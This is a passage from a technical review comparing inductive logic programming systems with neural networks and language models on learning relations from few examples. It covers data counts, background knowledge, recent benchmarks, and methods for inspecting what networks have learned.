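The neural logic machine solved harder problems than ∂ILP could. In the blocks world, a classic planning puzzle, the player has to rearrange stacks of blocks to match a target. The neural logic machine learned to do this in four in ten training runs, using puzzles with at most 12 blocks and learning from rewards without seeing correct moves. After a successful run, it completed every test puzzle with 50 blocks. Symbolic learners such as ∂ILP can learn from small training sets, but ∂ILP could not attempt this task because the number of rules it would have to consider grows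 exponentially with the number of predicates.

### Millions of what?

The "millions of examples" that Cropper and colleagues attribute to neural methods trace back to Dong and colleagues' paper. That paper lists the maximum number of training examples for each family task: 50,000 for having a father or a sister, 100,000 for "grandparent" and "uncle", and 200,000 for "maternal great uncle". Each example appears to be a whole family, since the paper also mentions the number of people in a training example.

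"Millions" is therefore at least five times too high as a count of families, but too low as a count of labels. Each family has 380 labelled pairs, so 100,000 families have 38 million labels, and "maternal great uncle" used up to 76 million. Including the failed runs can also bring the count to a million families per success, since two of ten runs with 200,000 families each succeeded, but only if every run used new families.

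∂ILP best fits the other half of the claim, that ILP needs "just a few" examples. It learned "grandparent" from one family of nine with 81 labelled pairs. The neural logic machine may have had 470,000 times as many labels for the same relation. This ratio doesn't measure how much more data the network needs, because Dong and colleagues generated their families by computer, with almost no effort, and report no attempt to find the smallest number that would work. In the direct comparison, they also gave ∂ILP and their own network families of the same size, and they gave no separate count of the examples ∂ILP used.

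The two systems also received different amounts of help. ∂ILP was given a template and the number of extra relations to invent. The neural logic machine had no rule templates, although Dong and colleagues chose the number of layers and the maximum number of arguments for each task. On this evidence, the critics are probably right that the network needs many more examples to learn a simple relation, but no experiment that varied the amount of data supports their figure.

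### Vehicles on bridges

Family trees suit symbolic learners because the facts are already clean symbols. For photographs, an object detector outputs labels with confidence scores, such as "vehicle, 0.7", and some of the labels are wrong.

Relying on detected objects is a serious problem for standard inductive logic programming (ILP) systems. *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (Hillerström and Burghouts, 2024) cites earlier work on V-LoL, a 2023 collection of visual logic puzzles. In that work, two common ILP systems, Aleph and Popper, typically failed to find the correct rules from detected objects, even with a state-of-the-art detector and careful cleaning of its output.

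Popper learns from failed rules. Suppose it is searching for "grandparent" and tests parent–father, which misses (a, f). It can then drop mother–father and father–father, because both are narrower and must miss the pair too. If a rule covers a negative example, Popper drops all broader rules. This saves much time, but one wrong fact can make Popper drop the correct rule and all similar rules.

Hillerström and Burghouts modified Popper to keep the detector's confidences and multiply them when a rule has several conditions. If the detector finds a vehicle with confidence 0.45, a bridge with 0.8, and the vehicle on the bridge with 0.9, then their version, Propper, gives "a vehicle is on a bridge" a confidence of 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.32. Ordinary Popper only accepts facts without confidences, so it has to apply a threshold first. A threshold of 0.5 discards the vehicle, and the rule fails. Propper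 also tolerates a small share of contradictory examples before it drops a rule.

One comparison used satellite images, some of which show a vehicle on a bridge. Negative images could also contain vehicles and bridges, so it wasn't enough to check which objects were present. The learners trained on one, two, four or eight positive images and as many negative ones. Propper did best throughout, ahead of a graph network and support vector machines (SVMs), an older statistical method. On the full set of images, which included those with wrong labels and bad detections, the scores of the graph network and the basic version of Popper fell to zero. Versions of Popper that tolerate some noise did about as well as the SVMs.

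The task with everyday photographs was to find those showing a person next to a car, given eight positive and eight negative examples. The score is F1, which is 1 if a system finds all the right pictures and no others. Propper reached 0.947, the SVM 0.668 and ordinary Popper 0.596. In one of five repetitions, Popper found no rule. Popper, a purely symbolic learner, therefore did worse than the SVM, a statistical one, with only 16 examples and on the kind of task where it should have an advantage. Propper did better because it combines a rule search with probabilities from a neural network.

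The 16 examples were also far from the only data involved, since the neural networks that recognised people, cars, vehicles and bridges were pretrained. The researchers chose two relations, "is on" and "is close", and computed them from the positions of the detected objects. "A vehicle is on a bridge" is a very short rule in that vocabulary. The vocabulary can also be misleading. For a person next to a car, the best rule Propper found was that a person is *on* a car, presumably because the two outlines overlap in a flat picture.

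### Logic tables for objects in pictures

*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) describes a system that learns its own predicates from raw pictures. The system first divides a picture into objects using slot attention, in which several vectors, called slots, compete to represent different parts of the picture. This component is pretrained without labels to reconstruct pictures.

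The system then turns every number in an object's vector into bits by comparing it with a series of thresholds. With thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the number 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0 and the number 0.3 becomes 1, 0, 0. For each pair of objects, the network compares the bits position by position, using a table with one entry for each of the four combinations (0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1). Training sets the entries, and the network uses the same tables for every pair. A table containing 1, 0, 0, 1 outputs 1 when two bits match, so comparing 0.6 with 0.3 gives 1, 0, 1. Later tables combine the results, and the system chooses the answer with the most ones.

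The design resembles the relational bottleneck, but the restriction is weaker because a table can also learn to copy a bit from one of the objects. Eren and colleagues tested it on the four tasks with written characters that Webb, Sinha and Cohen had used for ESBN. Here each picture contained several characters, and the network had to separate them itself. All the networks trained on only five of the 100 characters. The results table gives the percentage of correct answers for other characters. OCRA, a transformer, and the relation network both use the same slots.

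| Task | Logic tables | OCRA | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 98.6 | 88.0 | 77.3 |
| Find the pair with the same relation | 88.5 | 85.3 | 61.6 |
| Find the missing one of three | 84.4 | 86.4 | 52.1 |
| Complete a pattern such as ABA | 91.5 | 92.8 | 66.0 |

A relation network trained on five characters was 99.9% accurate on "same or different" in the ESBN experiment, where each character was a separate picture. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the lower accuracy of 77.3% in the other one fits the earlier finding that much of the difficulty is in separating the objects.

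The table doesn't show how many training pictures the networks needed, because the same five characters can appear in many pictures. Another test varied that number on a task where the network has to find the one rotated shape among three. With 100 training examples, the logic tables got 92.6% right, OCRA 56.5% and a slot-based Abstractor 34.8%, which is close to chance. With 1,000 examples, all the networks scored between 90% and 98%, so the logic tables had a large advantage only when data were very scarce.

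The advantage also did not hold on every task. When each picture contained two shapes and the networks had 100 examples, GAMR, a network without slots, scored 82.3% and the logic tables 77.5%. On puzzles similar to those of Barrett and colleagues, with three rules at once and unfamiliar shapes, the slot-based Abstractor scored 78.3% and the logic tables 70.4%. Eren and colleagues point out that their network has fewer weights and needs far less computation for its reasoning. They did not test an ILP system, so their results compare a hybrid only with neural networks.

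### Someone has to choose the symbols

A symbolic learner can distinguish only between states that its symbols describe differently. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. If the learner has only the fact that she is to the left of a ladder, it can't tell whether she is one step away or ten, or which way she is facing.

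One experiment compared a relational learner with neural agents on simplified versions of the games Kangaroo and Seaquest. After 300,000 training steps, a convolutional network that learned from the screen scored zero in both games, while the relational learner averaged 55 and 110. Such networks typically need millions of steps, so the experiment only measured early progress. The relational learner also had considerable help from a separate program, which extracted the objects from the screen, and from an expert, whom it could ask for advice three times in Kangaroo and five times in Seaquest.

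Such advice can also do harm. In one trial, Golivand and colleagues told the agent to always go up when on a ladder, and raised the value it assigned to that move. The agent began climbing down ladders so it could climb up them again.

Too much background knowledge also hinders learning, even when it is correct. Every additional predicate enlarges the search, especially for programs with several rules, and Cropper and colleagues describe irrelevant background knowledge as harmful to learning. Cropper and Dumančić call choosing suitable restrictions on the search a major challenge for ILP. Making that choice takes expertise, which isn't reflected in the number of training examples.

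### Whether background knowledge counts as data

Cropper and Dumančić give an example that makes a strong case for counting background knowledge as well as training examples. An ILP system could learn to sort lists from two positive examples, such as [2, 1] becoming [1, 2], and two negative ones. The program it finds is quicksort, which works for lists of any length. But its background knowledge includes a relation that splits a list into the elements up to a given value and those above it, and another that joins two lists. Splitting is the central idea of quicksort, so although the system learns to sort from four examples, most of the algorithm comes from its background knowledge.

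However, such knowledge can't sensibly be added to the number of examples. One line of code can define addition for all whole numbers, so it is worth infinitely many examples if we count the facts it implies, but almost nothing if we count its text. The value of such knowledge depends on the task. In the search for "grandparent", the relation "parent" saved two examples, while the template reduced 351 rules to nine. That reduction would take six labels if each label halved the list. Nobody can do this calculation for larger problems, because it requires listing everything the learner would otherwise have considered.

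It also matters who has to provide the information. Cropper and Dumančić mention a feature of Microsoft Excel that learns from a user's examples how to transform text. No user would type in thousands of examples, but the designers can write the background knowledge once for everyone. With a pretrained object detector, too, the developers do the work instead of the user, and the result serves many tasks.

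Some ILP systems learn their own background knowledge, which makes it harder to distinguish from training data. Cropper and colleagues describe a version of Metagol that solves the easy tasks in a set first and reuses the resulting programs in the harder ones. The examples for the easy tasks are then also training data for the harder ones. A successor, Playgol, makes up its own practice tasks before it turns to the user's, which reduces the number of labelled examples it needs.

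The most informative comparisons give both kinds of learner the same knowledge and then vary the examples. Hillerström and Burghouts came closest to this. Their rule learners and graph network worked from the same detected objects and trained on the same few images, and the best rule learner clearly outperformed the network. But that rule learner searched only short rules about two relations, which the researchers had chosen with such patterns in mind. They tested only one pattern in the satellite images and used at most 16 training images, so they did not find out how many the graph network would need to catch up.

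## Large pretrained models that learn relations from a few examples

Large language models can also learn a relation from a few examples in the prompt. The user includes a new case or asks for the rule, and the model continues the text with an answer. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights.

One puzzle by Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, has only two examples, each a train with a single car. The eastbound train has a long car and the westbound train a short one, and the two are otherwise alike. The task is to write a rule for eastbound trains, and the intended answer is a small logic program:

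eastbound(Train) ← has_car(Train, Car), car_len(Car, long)

A language model that writes this rule has needed two examples, or two examples and everything in its pretraining data.

Models acquire the ability to learn from a prompt through training. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work in which transformers trained on synthetic data learned new linear functions and decision trees from examples in the prompt. If every training sequence contains a different function, memorising one doesn't help with the others, so the weights have to store a way of working out functions from examples. The differentiable neural computer learned to use new maps for the same reason.

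### Ranking seven pictures

If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Psychologists call this transitive inference, and test it in people and animals by training them only on neighbouring pairs. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the same test to small transformers with two attention layers. They used seven pictures of written characters, ranked from A to G. The network was shown two of them and had to pick the higher-ranked one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

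One network learned a fixed ranking of pictures in its weights. It trained on six pairs of neighbouring pictures, each shown in both orders, which made 12 distinct questions. Training took 14,000 batches of 128, or about 1.8 million presentations. The network then did better than chance on pairs at every distance in the ranking and, like people and animals, did best on pictures that were far apart.

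Another network had to infer the ranking from its prompt. Each of its 5.1 million training sequences ranked a new set of seven pictures, listed the 12 questions about neighbours with their answers, and then repeated one of these questions. The network learned to answer the repeated questions perfectly by finding the matching pair in the prompt and copying the answer, but its accuracy was at chance on pairs such as B and D. It beat chance on pairs that included A or G, but this doesn't require transitive inference, because A is always the higher of the two and G always the lower.

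Copying was a reasonable thing to learn, because nothing in the training data indicated that the relation was transitive, and many relations aren't (a parent's parent is not a parent). When Geerts and colleagues added distant pairs to the training questions, the network learned to infer how those pairs were related from the prompt.

A different kind of pretraining, which included no rankings, had the same effect. Geerts and colleagues trained a network on linear regression problems. Each sequence gave 12 examples of x and y, with y = Wx plus some noise, and W changed from one sequence to the next. On the ranking test, with no further training, this network inferred the order of distant pairs from the neighbouring pairs in its prompt. The result held in ten runs with different random starts. The network's pretraining took 50,000 batches, compared with 40,000 for the network that copied, so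 the amount of training can't explain much of the difference.

A linear function gives each picture a score and compares two pictures by subtracting their scores. If the scores of neighbouring pictures must differ by 1, pictures A to G can have scores of 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. B's score then exceeds D's by 2 and A's exceeds G's by 6, although nobody labelled those pairs. Small errors in the scores are less likely to reverse a large difference than a small one, which would explain why accuracy rises with distance.

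Geerts and colleagues also tested language models from 2025, including versions of Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3 and GPT-5, on size rankings of 20 items. The models did better when a ranking matched the real world (a whale is larger than a dolphin, which is larger than a goldfish) than when it reversed it, so they probably relied partly on prior knowledge. In all but the smallest model, a prompt to imagine the items on a number line worked better than a prompt to imagine them on a circle, where "larger" eventually leads back to the start. The difference was greatest where real-world knowledge didn't help. The models had to answer yes or no without writing out their reasoning, so their scores are weak evidence of what they could do with reasoning switched on.

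### More things to relate at once

"Larger than" relates two things, but other relations involve many more. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) presents a benchmark for testing whether relating more things makes a task harder. The paper defines relational complexity as the smallest number of independently varying things that a solver must keep in mind at once for one step of reasoning.

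One item is a grid with the rows (723, 38, 761), (152, 204, 356) and (233, 279, ?). The first two numbers in each row add up to the third, so the correct choice among the eight options is 512. An n × n grid of this kind has a relational complexity of n, so this one has a complexity of 3. In some grids, the solver must work out which columns to subtract instead of add.

The researchers tested three models from late 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2. Guessing gets 12.5%.

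| Rule for the numbers | Relational complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same, or rising or falling by a fixed step along each row | 1 or 2 | About 91% or more, even on 30 × 30 grids |
| Each is the sum of four earlier ones in a three-dimensional block | 4 | 56–64% on small blocks, 77–87% on large ones |
| Each is the sum of five earlier ones in a block | 5 | 41–50% on small blocks, 53–64% on large ones |
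| Every row has the same n numbers in a different order | n | About 12% for Claude and Gemini when n is 30 |
| The last in each row is the sum of the others, with some subtracted | n | 21% for GPT-5.2 and chance for the others when n is 9 |

The blocks are good evidence that size alone isn't the problem, since accuracy rose with larger inputs when the complexity stayed the same.

The evidence from the growing grids is weaker. The paper gives a chemistry task with up to 50 molecules a complexity of only 2, because a solver can compare one molecule at a time with a running result. The same reasoning could apply to the grids, since a solver can also add up a row of numbers with a running total, or tick off the numbers in a reordered row one by one. A 9 × 9 grid with sums also has 256 possible combinations of plus and minus signs, so a low score may reflect the length of the calculation more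 than the number of things to relate.

A biology task has a similar problem. The models had to find distantly related species that share a stretch of DNA, and an answer counted only if it named exactly the right set. Average accuracy fell from 35% with four such species to 1% with 25. But a model with a 77% chance of finding each species, however many there were, would find all four 35% of the time and all 25 about 0.1% of the time. The steep fall therefore doesn't show that each species is harder to find when there are 25 than when there are four.

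More computation helped little within the range tested. Raising the token limit from 4,096 to 16,384 improved accuracy on two of the number tasks by about two or three percentage points. Adding a worked example to the prompt improved accuracy on the chemistry tasks by three to seven points. Both token limits are modest for a reasoning model, and stronger models have since replaced all three models tested, so the scores don't show the limits of current models.

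### Language models that write rules

When a model writes out its rule instead of answering yes or no, readers can see which rule it used and a program can check it. Helff and colleagues built 20 levels from their train puzzles. Over the levels, the number of labelled trains rises from 2 to 32, the rules get longer and the trains become more varied. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in a single attempt.

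| Model | Basic, 2–6 trains | Easy, 6–12 trains | Medium, 14–22 trains | Hard, 24–32 trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 100 | 90 | 72 | 46 |
| o3 (2025) | 99 | 93 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93 | 29 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 70 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The same Llama after training on such puzzles | 96 | 54 | 18 | 5 |

Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-5 and o3 reason at length before they answer. GPT-4o's rules were all syntactically valid logic programs, but they did not separate the trains.

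The checking program accepts any rule that classifies the listed trains correctly, even one that would fail on the next train. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests for such rules. Each of its puzzles has several small worlds of up to 12 objects, with properties P and Q and relations R and S that have no meaning outside the puzzle. The model must write one formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world. One of the harder rules picks out x if every object that x is related to by R is related by S to some object.

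Grok 4, from 2025, was the best language model on puzzles with all the facts visible, solving 50.7% of 375. GPT-5.4, from early 2026, solved 93.5% of a set with some facts hidden, but a formula passes there if it fits under at least one way of filling in the hidden facts. When Batzoglou tried the successful formulas on new worlds, those close in length to the intended rule still worked far more often than long ones full of special cases, which supports ILP's preference for short programs.

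In *ALBI* (2026), Benterki, Vain and colleagues compared language models directly with the ILP system Popper. They replaced the part of Popper that proposes rules with a language model. The model receives the background knowledge and all the examples and suggests three rules. A logic program tests them, and the errors go into the next prompt. The models date from early 2026. Every system solved all 30 tasks, which came from Popper's own benchmark.

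| System | Rounds, original names | Rounds, names hidden | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | not affected | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 |

With three rules per round, the language models suggested about four or five rules per task, not far below Popper's seven rounds, but Popper was several times faster. More interestingly, people had to give Popper the types of the arguments and limits on the number of variables, conditions and rules, while the language models worked without these. The language models also used operations that nobody had listed for them, such as "is not equal to".

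When every learner gets a perfect score, the scores can't be used to tell which is better. They also measure only whether a rule fits the given examples. In one task without negative examples, GPT 5.4 Pro shortened a correct rule into a wrong one that still fit them.

On harder puzzles, language models and symbolic search seem to complement each other. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) returned to the puzzles with meaningless relations and added a program that repairs the model's formula and passes on the remaining errors. On a difficult subset, average success rose from 29.9% to 59.4% over up to six rounds. Repeating the original question up to six times did worse in all nine comparisons, by 6 to 25 percentage points. The combination and purely symbolic solvers each found some formulas that the other missed.

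### Whether the models already knew the rules

Popper's tasks are public, so the models' pretraining data may have included them or their solutions. Hiding the predicate names partly tests for this. Benterki and colleagues replaced every predicate with a label such as p1, and the score was still perfect, which rules out simple reliance on words like "parent". A model could still recognise a familiar program by its structure.

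Generating new puzzles prevents a model from remembering the answer to a particular puzzle, but the kind of rule still isn't new. Trains with cars of different shapes have been a standard example in machine learning since 1980, and "has a long car" is an ordinary idea.

A better test uses rules that nobody has published. *What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?* (2026) tests models on families of problems with invented hidden rules. It measures how much of the benefit of knowing the true rule a model can recover by inferring a rule from data. The stronger model recovered 60% of that benefit in one family, came close to the pass mark in another, and failed in a third. It also passed on a classic problem, but there it may have remembered the theory. So a model can infer a rule without recalling it, though these models do so unreliably.

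Models may also fall back on common patterns. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026), models had to infer a grammatical feature of a language from examples. Once they could no longer recognise the language, they tended to give the pattern most common among the world's languages. The paper also warns that a cipher may not hide which language a text is in, because the accents on its letters can reveal it.

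*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic so that recalling the ordinary ones gives wrong answers. Most of the models tested did better when given the new rule without examples than when given 512 examples without the rule. They had trouble inferring the rule even from far more examples than an ILP system usually gets, and this was not simply because they treated the examples as noise.

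### Two ways to count

The theory of learning from a list of rules helps explain why pretraining can save so many examples. Suppose a learner gives every rule a probability in advance and returns the most probable rule that fits. The earlier bound then becomes

m ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where p is the probability it gave the correct rule. With a million equally probable rules and ε = δ = 0.05, this is 337 examples, as before. If pretraining has raised p to one in nine, it is 104, exactly what a template that leaves nine candidates would achieve. If pretraining has made the correct rule seem absurd, with p at one in a trillion, the bound rises to 613. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses language models in this role, to judge in advance which Python programs are likely.

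The best argument for counting only the examples in the prompt is that pretraining and a template do the same job in this formula, so it seems unfair to count one as data and the other as nothing. People supplied the relation "parent", the chain template and the decision to describe trains by the length of their cars. They had learned over many years what tends to matter, and ILP's example counts leave that experience out. A language model, like a pretrained object detector, also serves many tasks, so someone who needs a rule for trains has to supply only the trains. The two sources of prior knowledge can also be combined, and *ADVENT* (2026) does this by using language models to invent predicates for ILP.

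The argument for counting the pretraining corpus is that critics claimed neural networks need a great deal of data to learn relations, and a network that can learn from two examples only after vast pretraining doesn't refute this. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) is a clear case, because its training data consist only of rule problems. The network trains on millions of synthetic formulas and can then produce a rule for a new problem without further training. The number of training formulas per problem depends on how much the network is used. If it trained on five million formulas, that would be a million per problem if people used it for five problems, but only one per problem if they used it for five million.

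Background knowledge in ILP is also usually short enough to read. Anyone can check that the eight facts about the family in the "grandparent" problem don't include the definition of a grandparent. A language model's training corpus almost certainly contains that definition many times, so "grandparent" is a poor test of whether the model can learn a relation from examples.

Symbolic learners therefore start with background knowledge too, but this doesn't make the amount of that knowledge equal to the amount of pretraining. For someone choosing a tool, the relevant quantities are the number of examples in the prompt and the price of running the model. A claim about how much data neural networks need has to include the pretraining data, whose content matters as well as its size. Geerts and colleagues could show that content matters because they controlled everything their small transformers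 trained on. Doing the same for a language model would require one whose training data are open to inspection.

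## Whether the learned relations can be inspected

An ILP system outputs the rule it has learned, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned in its weights. The complaint that these weights are unreadable covers three separate questions: which facts the network uses to reach an answer, what relation it has learned, and whether a written statement of that relation matches what the network computes.

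Even for "grandparent", knowing which facts a network used doesn't settle which relation it has learned. Suppose a network outputs that i is a grandparent of b, and someone finds that it used exactly two facts, that i is the mother of a and that a is the father of b. Four of the nine two-step rules considered earlier fit these facts: parent–parent, mother–father, mother–parent and parent–father. Anyone who proposes parent–parent as the learned rule still has to check that the network follows it in other families.

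Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal values. If the probe succeeds, the values contain the fact, but the network may not use it. Suppose a row of memory holds one number for a station and another for the colour of its line on the map, and the network's answers depend only on the station. A probe could read the colour perfectly, yet changing the colour would never change an answer. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to intervene, for example by overwriting a number and running the network again.

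### What a differentiable neural computer has in its memory

Graves and colleagues probed the memory of a differentiable neural computer that had just received the map of the London Underground. They used logistic regression, which computes a probability from a sum of a memory row's entries, weighted by learned values. The probe recovered the triple of origin, destination and line in each row, such as the connection from Victoria to Green Park. It also recovered the question's incomplete triples, which contain a line but no destination.

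The same method works on the keys the controller sends to the memory. The last key in a seven-step journey decoded as a triple without a destination. The memory location that matched this key held the whole triple, including the answer, Tottenham Court Road.

The read modes, which set each head's mix of content lookup and following links, can be interpreted without a probe because the design defines their meaning. They are the evidence that the two heads divide the work on the Underground task. Together with the decoded keys, they give a fairly complete account of the procedure.

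This is much more than one would expect from Evans and Grefenstette's remark that such procedures are "not inspectable". But it is still an observation of the network, not an intervention. A direct test would overwrite Green Park in the first triple with another station and check whether the journey continues from there. In a test with an enlarged memory, Shamshoum and colleagues restored the network's accuracy by sharpening the content lookup, which gives some indirect support to the idea that the answers depend on that lookup.

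On the Underground, however, the relations are part of the input. The triples include "one stop north on the Victoria line", and the network only had to learn how to follow it. "Maternal great uncle" would be a better test, because its meaning is in the weights and not in the facts about Freya's family. Decoding the memory would recover the family tree, but not the definition of a great uncle. Decoding the keys during the ten planning steps might do better, if they showed the network looking up a mother three times and then a son. Graves and colleagues published decodings for the Underground and the block puzzle, but not for the family tree task.

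In 800 random episodes of a block puzzle, Graves and colleagues used logistic regression to predict the network's moves from its memory just after it had stored a goal, many steps before it had to act. The regression predicted the first move correctly 89% of the time, compared with 17% for a prediction from move frequencies alone. Graves and colleagues conclude that the network had made a plan and stored it in memory.

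The 17% baseline rules out a probe that has merely learned which opening moves are common. But the probe could still be computing the move itself, because the memory also holds the conditions of the goal, and a condition such as "block 6 below block 2" suggests which blocks to move. A logistic regression can only add up weighted entries, so it probably can't do much of this computation. Training the same probe on the goal and the starting board, as the network received them, would test this. Even if that probe did much worse, the 89% result would show only that the memory contains the plan. Showing that the network uses the plan would require changing the stored plan and getting a different move.

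### Why the outputs of g have no names

A relation network's comparisons are in the outputs of the function g, which produces a vector for every pair of objects, rather than in a memory that could be decoded. There is no reason to expect training to make one entry of the vector stand for "left of" and another for "same colour", because many different versions of g lead to exactly the same answers.

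Suppose g outputs two numbers for each pair: a, which is 1 if the first object is left of the second, and b, which is 1 if they have the same colour. In one picture, the totals over all pairs are A = 3 and B = 5. Another network might output a + b and a + 2b instead, giving totals of 8 and 13. Its f can recover the original totals, since 2 × 8 − 13 = 3 and 13 − 8 = 5. The two networks can therefore give the same answer for every picture, so no amount of training data favours the one with readable outputs. The second network still encodes "left of", but only as a combination of its two outputs.

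A probe could find such a combination, but only for a relation that someone had thought of and had labels for, such as "left of".

### Heatmaps for the relation network

The usual way to explain a network's answer about a picture is a heatmap, which scores each pixel's contribution to the answer. Heatmaps are easy to produce but hard to check, because nobody knows which pixels the network really used. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) addressed this problem with computer-drawn scenes in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They retrained a relation network on CLEVR, where it reached 93.3% accuracy, and then made 10,000 new scenes with a record of which pixels belong to which object.

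About 40,000 of their questions concern one object, as in "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A good heatmap should concentrate on that sphere. Their main measure is

mass accuracy = total score on the right object / total score in the whole picture

They also wrote 100,000 complex questions, which involve relations between objects. The table gives the average mass accuracy of five of the ten methods they compared, for questions the network answered correctly. For complex questions, the right objects are those the question singles out, such as the brown sphere in a question about things the same size as the brown sphere. Questions that involve counting are left out.

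| Method | Simple questions, right object | Simple questions, any object | Complex questions, right objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The gradient is the simplest of these. It predicts how much the answer's score would change if a pixel were changed very slightly. Integrated gradients add up these effects along a path from a blank image to the real one.

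Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the answer's score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. In the version that worked best, each unit divides its score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If a unit has a score of 6 and its inputs contributed 2, 1 and −1, they receive 4, 2 and 0.

A heatmap that outlined every object would put less than a fifth of its total on the right one, because the scenes contain three to ten objects. The best method's value of 0.85 therefore means that it picks out what the question is about. On average, the best heatmaps were also more accurate when the network was very confident.

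The results depend heavily on the choice of method, however, and on its settings. Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and report the best. For integrated gradients, the best variant used a uniform grey image as the blank picture. With a black one, which the method's inventors had used, mass accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.27. Someone explaining a network's answers about real photographs has no record of the right pixels, so they can't tune a method this way.

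The test is also somewhat circular, because it assumes that a network that answers correctly has used the object in question. This assumption is hard to doubt for questions about colour, which appears only on the object itself, and the best method scored 0.87 on those questions. For questions about shape, the network could also use the object's shadow, which counts as background. The assumption doesn't help with wrong answers, where an explanation would be most useful.

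Earlier studies had ranked the methods differently. One test replaces a network's weights with random ones and checks whether the heatmap changes, as it should if it depends on what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation failed that test and Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues found the opposite order and argue that a randomised network is too different from the one people want to explain. Both tests seem to me reasonable minimum requirements, so it is awkward that some methods pass only one.

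Heatmaps have a more basic limit for relations. "Is there a cube left of the sphere?" and "Is there a cube right of the sphere?" could produce identical heatmaps, with the cube and the sphere highlighted in both. Stopping the backward pass at the sum over pairs would give a score for each of the 4,096 comparisons instead of each pixel. These scores would identify the pairs that matter, but not what g compares.

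### Changing the input

Moving a cube to the other side of a sphere and repeating the question distinguishes "left of" from "right of". Because tests like this intervene on the scene, they show what the answers depend on, and they don't require examining the network's internals.

Tartaglini and colleagues tested the transformer trained on coloured shapes by varying shape separately from colour and texture. They found that the relation it had learned was closer to "same colour and texture" than to "same". Its attention weights alone would not have established this. They are as easy to print as the read weights of a differentiable neural computer, but they measure only how much one token receives from another, not how later layers use it.

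Such tests distinguish only the relations that someone thought to compare. If the researchers had not separated colour from shape, the transformer would have appeared to have learned the relation "same".

Do and colleagues trained small graph networks on ARC puzzles. They used a kind of heatmap for graphs to identify the nodes and connections that mattered most to a prediction, and they removed parts of the system to see what failed. They also changed the network's input. In the puzzle about recolouring regions of fewer than three tiles, people made two common mistakes. Some recoloured all the blue and grey regions and others only the blue ones, but both groups went by colour and ignored size. The researchers' program searches for the graph, with its choice of objects, features and connections, that leads a network to a given human answer, right or wrong.

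This search can tie an error to a missing feature, which most explanations don't do. But each new graph requires training a new network, so the search is better evidence about what a network can learn from a given description of the puzzle than about what any one trained network computes.

### Networks that come with rules

Each weight in ∂ILP belongs to a rule that a person can read, so ∂ILP avoids unnamed units. After training, a user can print the rules with the most weight. These show what relation the system has learned, as long as nearly all the weight is on them.

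If training leaves the weight spread over several rules, the printout can misrepresent the system. In the simplified version with nine candidate rules for "grandparent", suppose training stops with weights of 0.40 on father–parent, 0.35 on parent–father and 0.25 on mother–parent. The system outputs "yes" for a pair if the rules that cover it have a total weight above 0.5.

- For (i, b), the link runs through a mother and then a father. Parent–father and mother–parent cover it, with a total of 0.60, so the system says "yes". The heaviest rule, father–parent, doesn't cover it.
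- For (a, g), the link runs through a father and then a mother. Only father–parent covers it, so the total is 0.40 and the system says "no", while the heaviest rule says "yes".

A successful run should end with much more lopsided weights, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik's *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* lists ∂ILP among the systems whose designers offer no formal guarantee about how the extracted rules relate to the trained model. The paper adds that researchers usually judge such rules only by inspecting them, which can show whether a rule is sensible but not whether the model follows it.

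The neural logic machine does not store its rules as a list that can be printed, but Dong and colleagues observed how trained networks behave. When a network learned to sort numbers by swapping two at a time, they could interpret its method as selection sort, bubble sort or another known algorithm, depending on the settings and the random start.

The number of swaps gives a rough check on such interpretations. In the main results, the network took 45 swaps on average to sort 50 numbers. If the numbers start in random order, selection sort, which moves each number straight to its final place, needs about 45.5 swaps on average, and bubble sort, which swaps only neighbours, needs about 612. So the network was not using bubble sort there. But every method that never wastes a swap has the same average as selection sort, so the count narrows down the procedure without identifying it.

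### A rule that contradicts its own model

Tena Cucala and colleagues define precisely how a set of rules can match a model. The rules are sound if, for any input facts, the model predicts everything the rules derive. They are complete if they derive everything the model predicts, and faithful if they are both sound and complete.

They applied these definitions to Neural-LP, an influential system that learns weights for chains of relations and then converts the weights into rules. They found that the rules can predict facts that the model does not, and can miss facts that it does predict. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) shows the same for DRUM, a successor with better results, and illustrates the problem with a tiny model.

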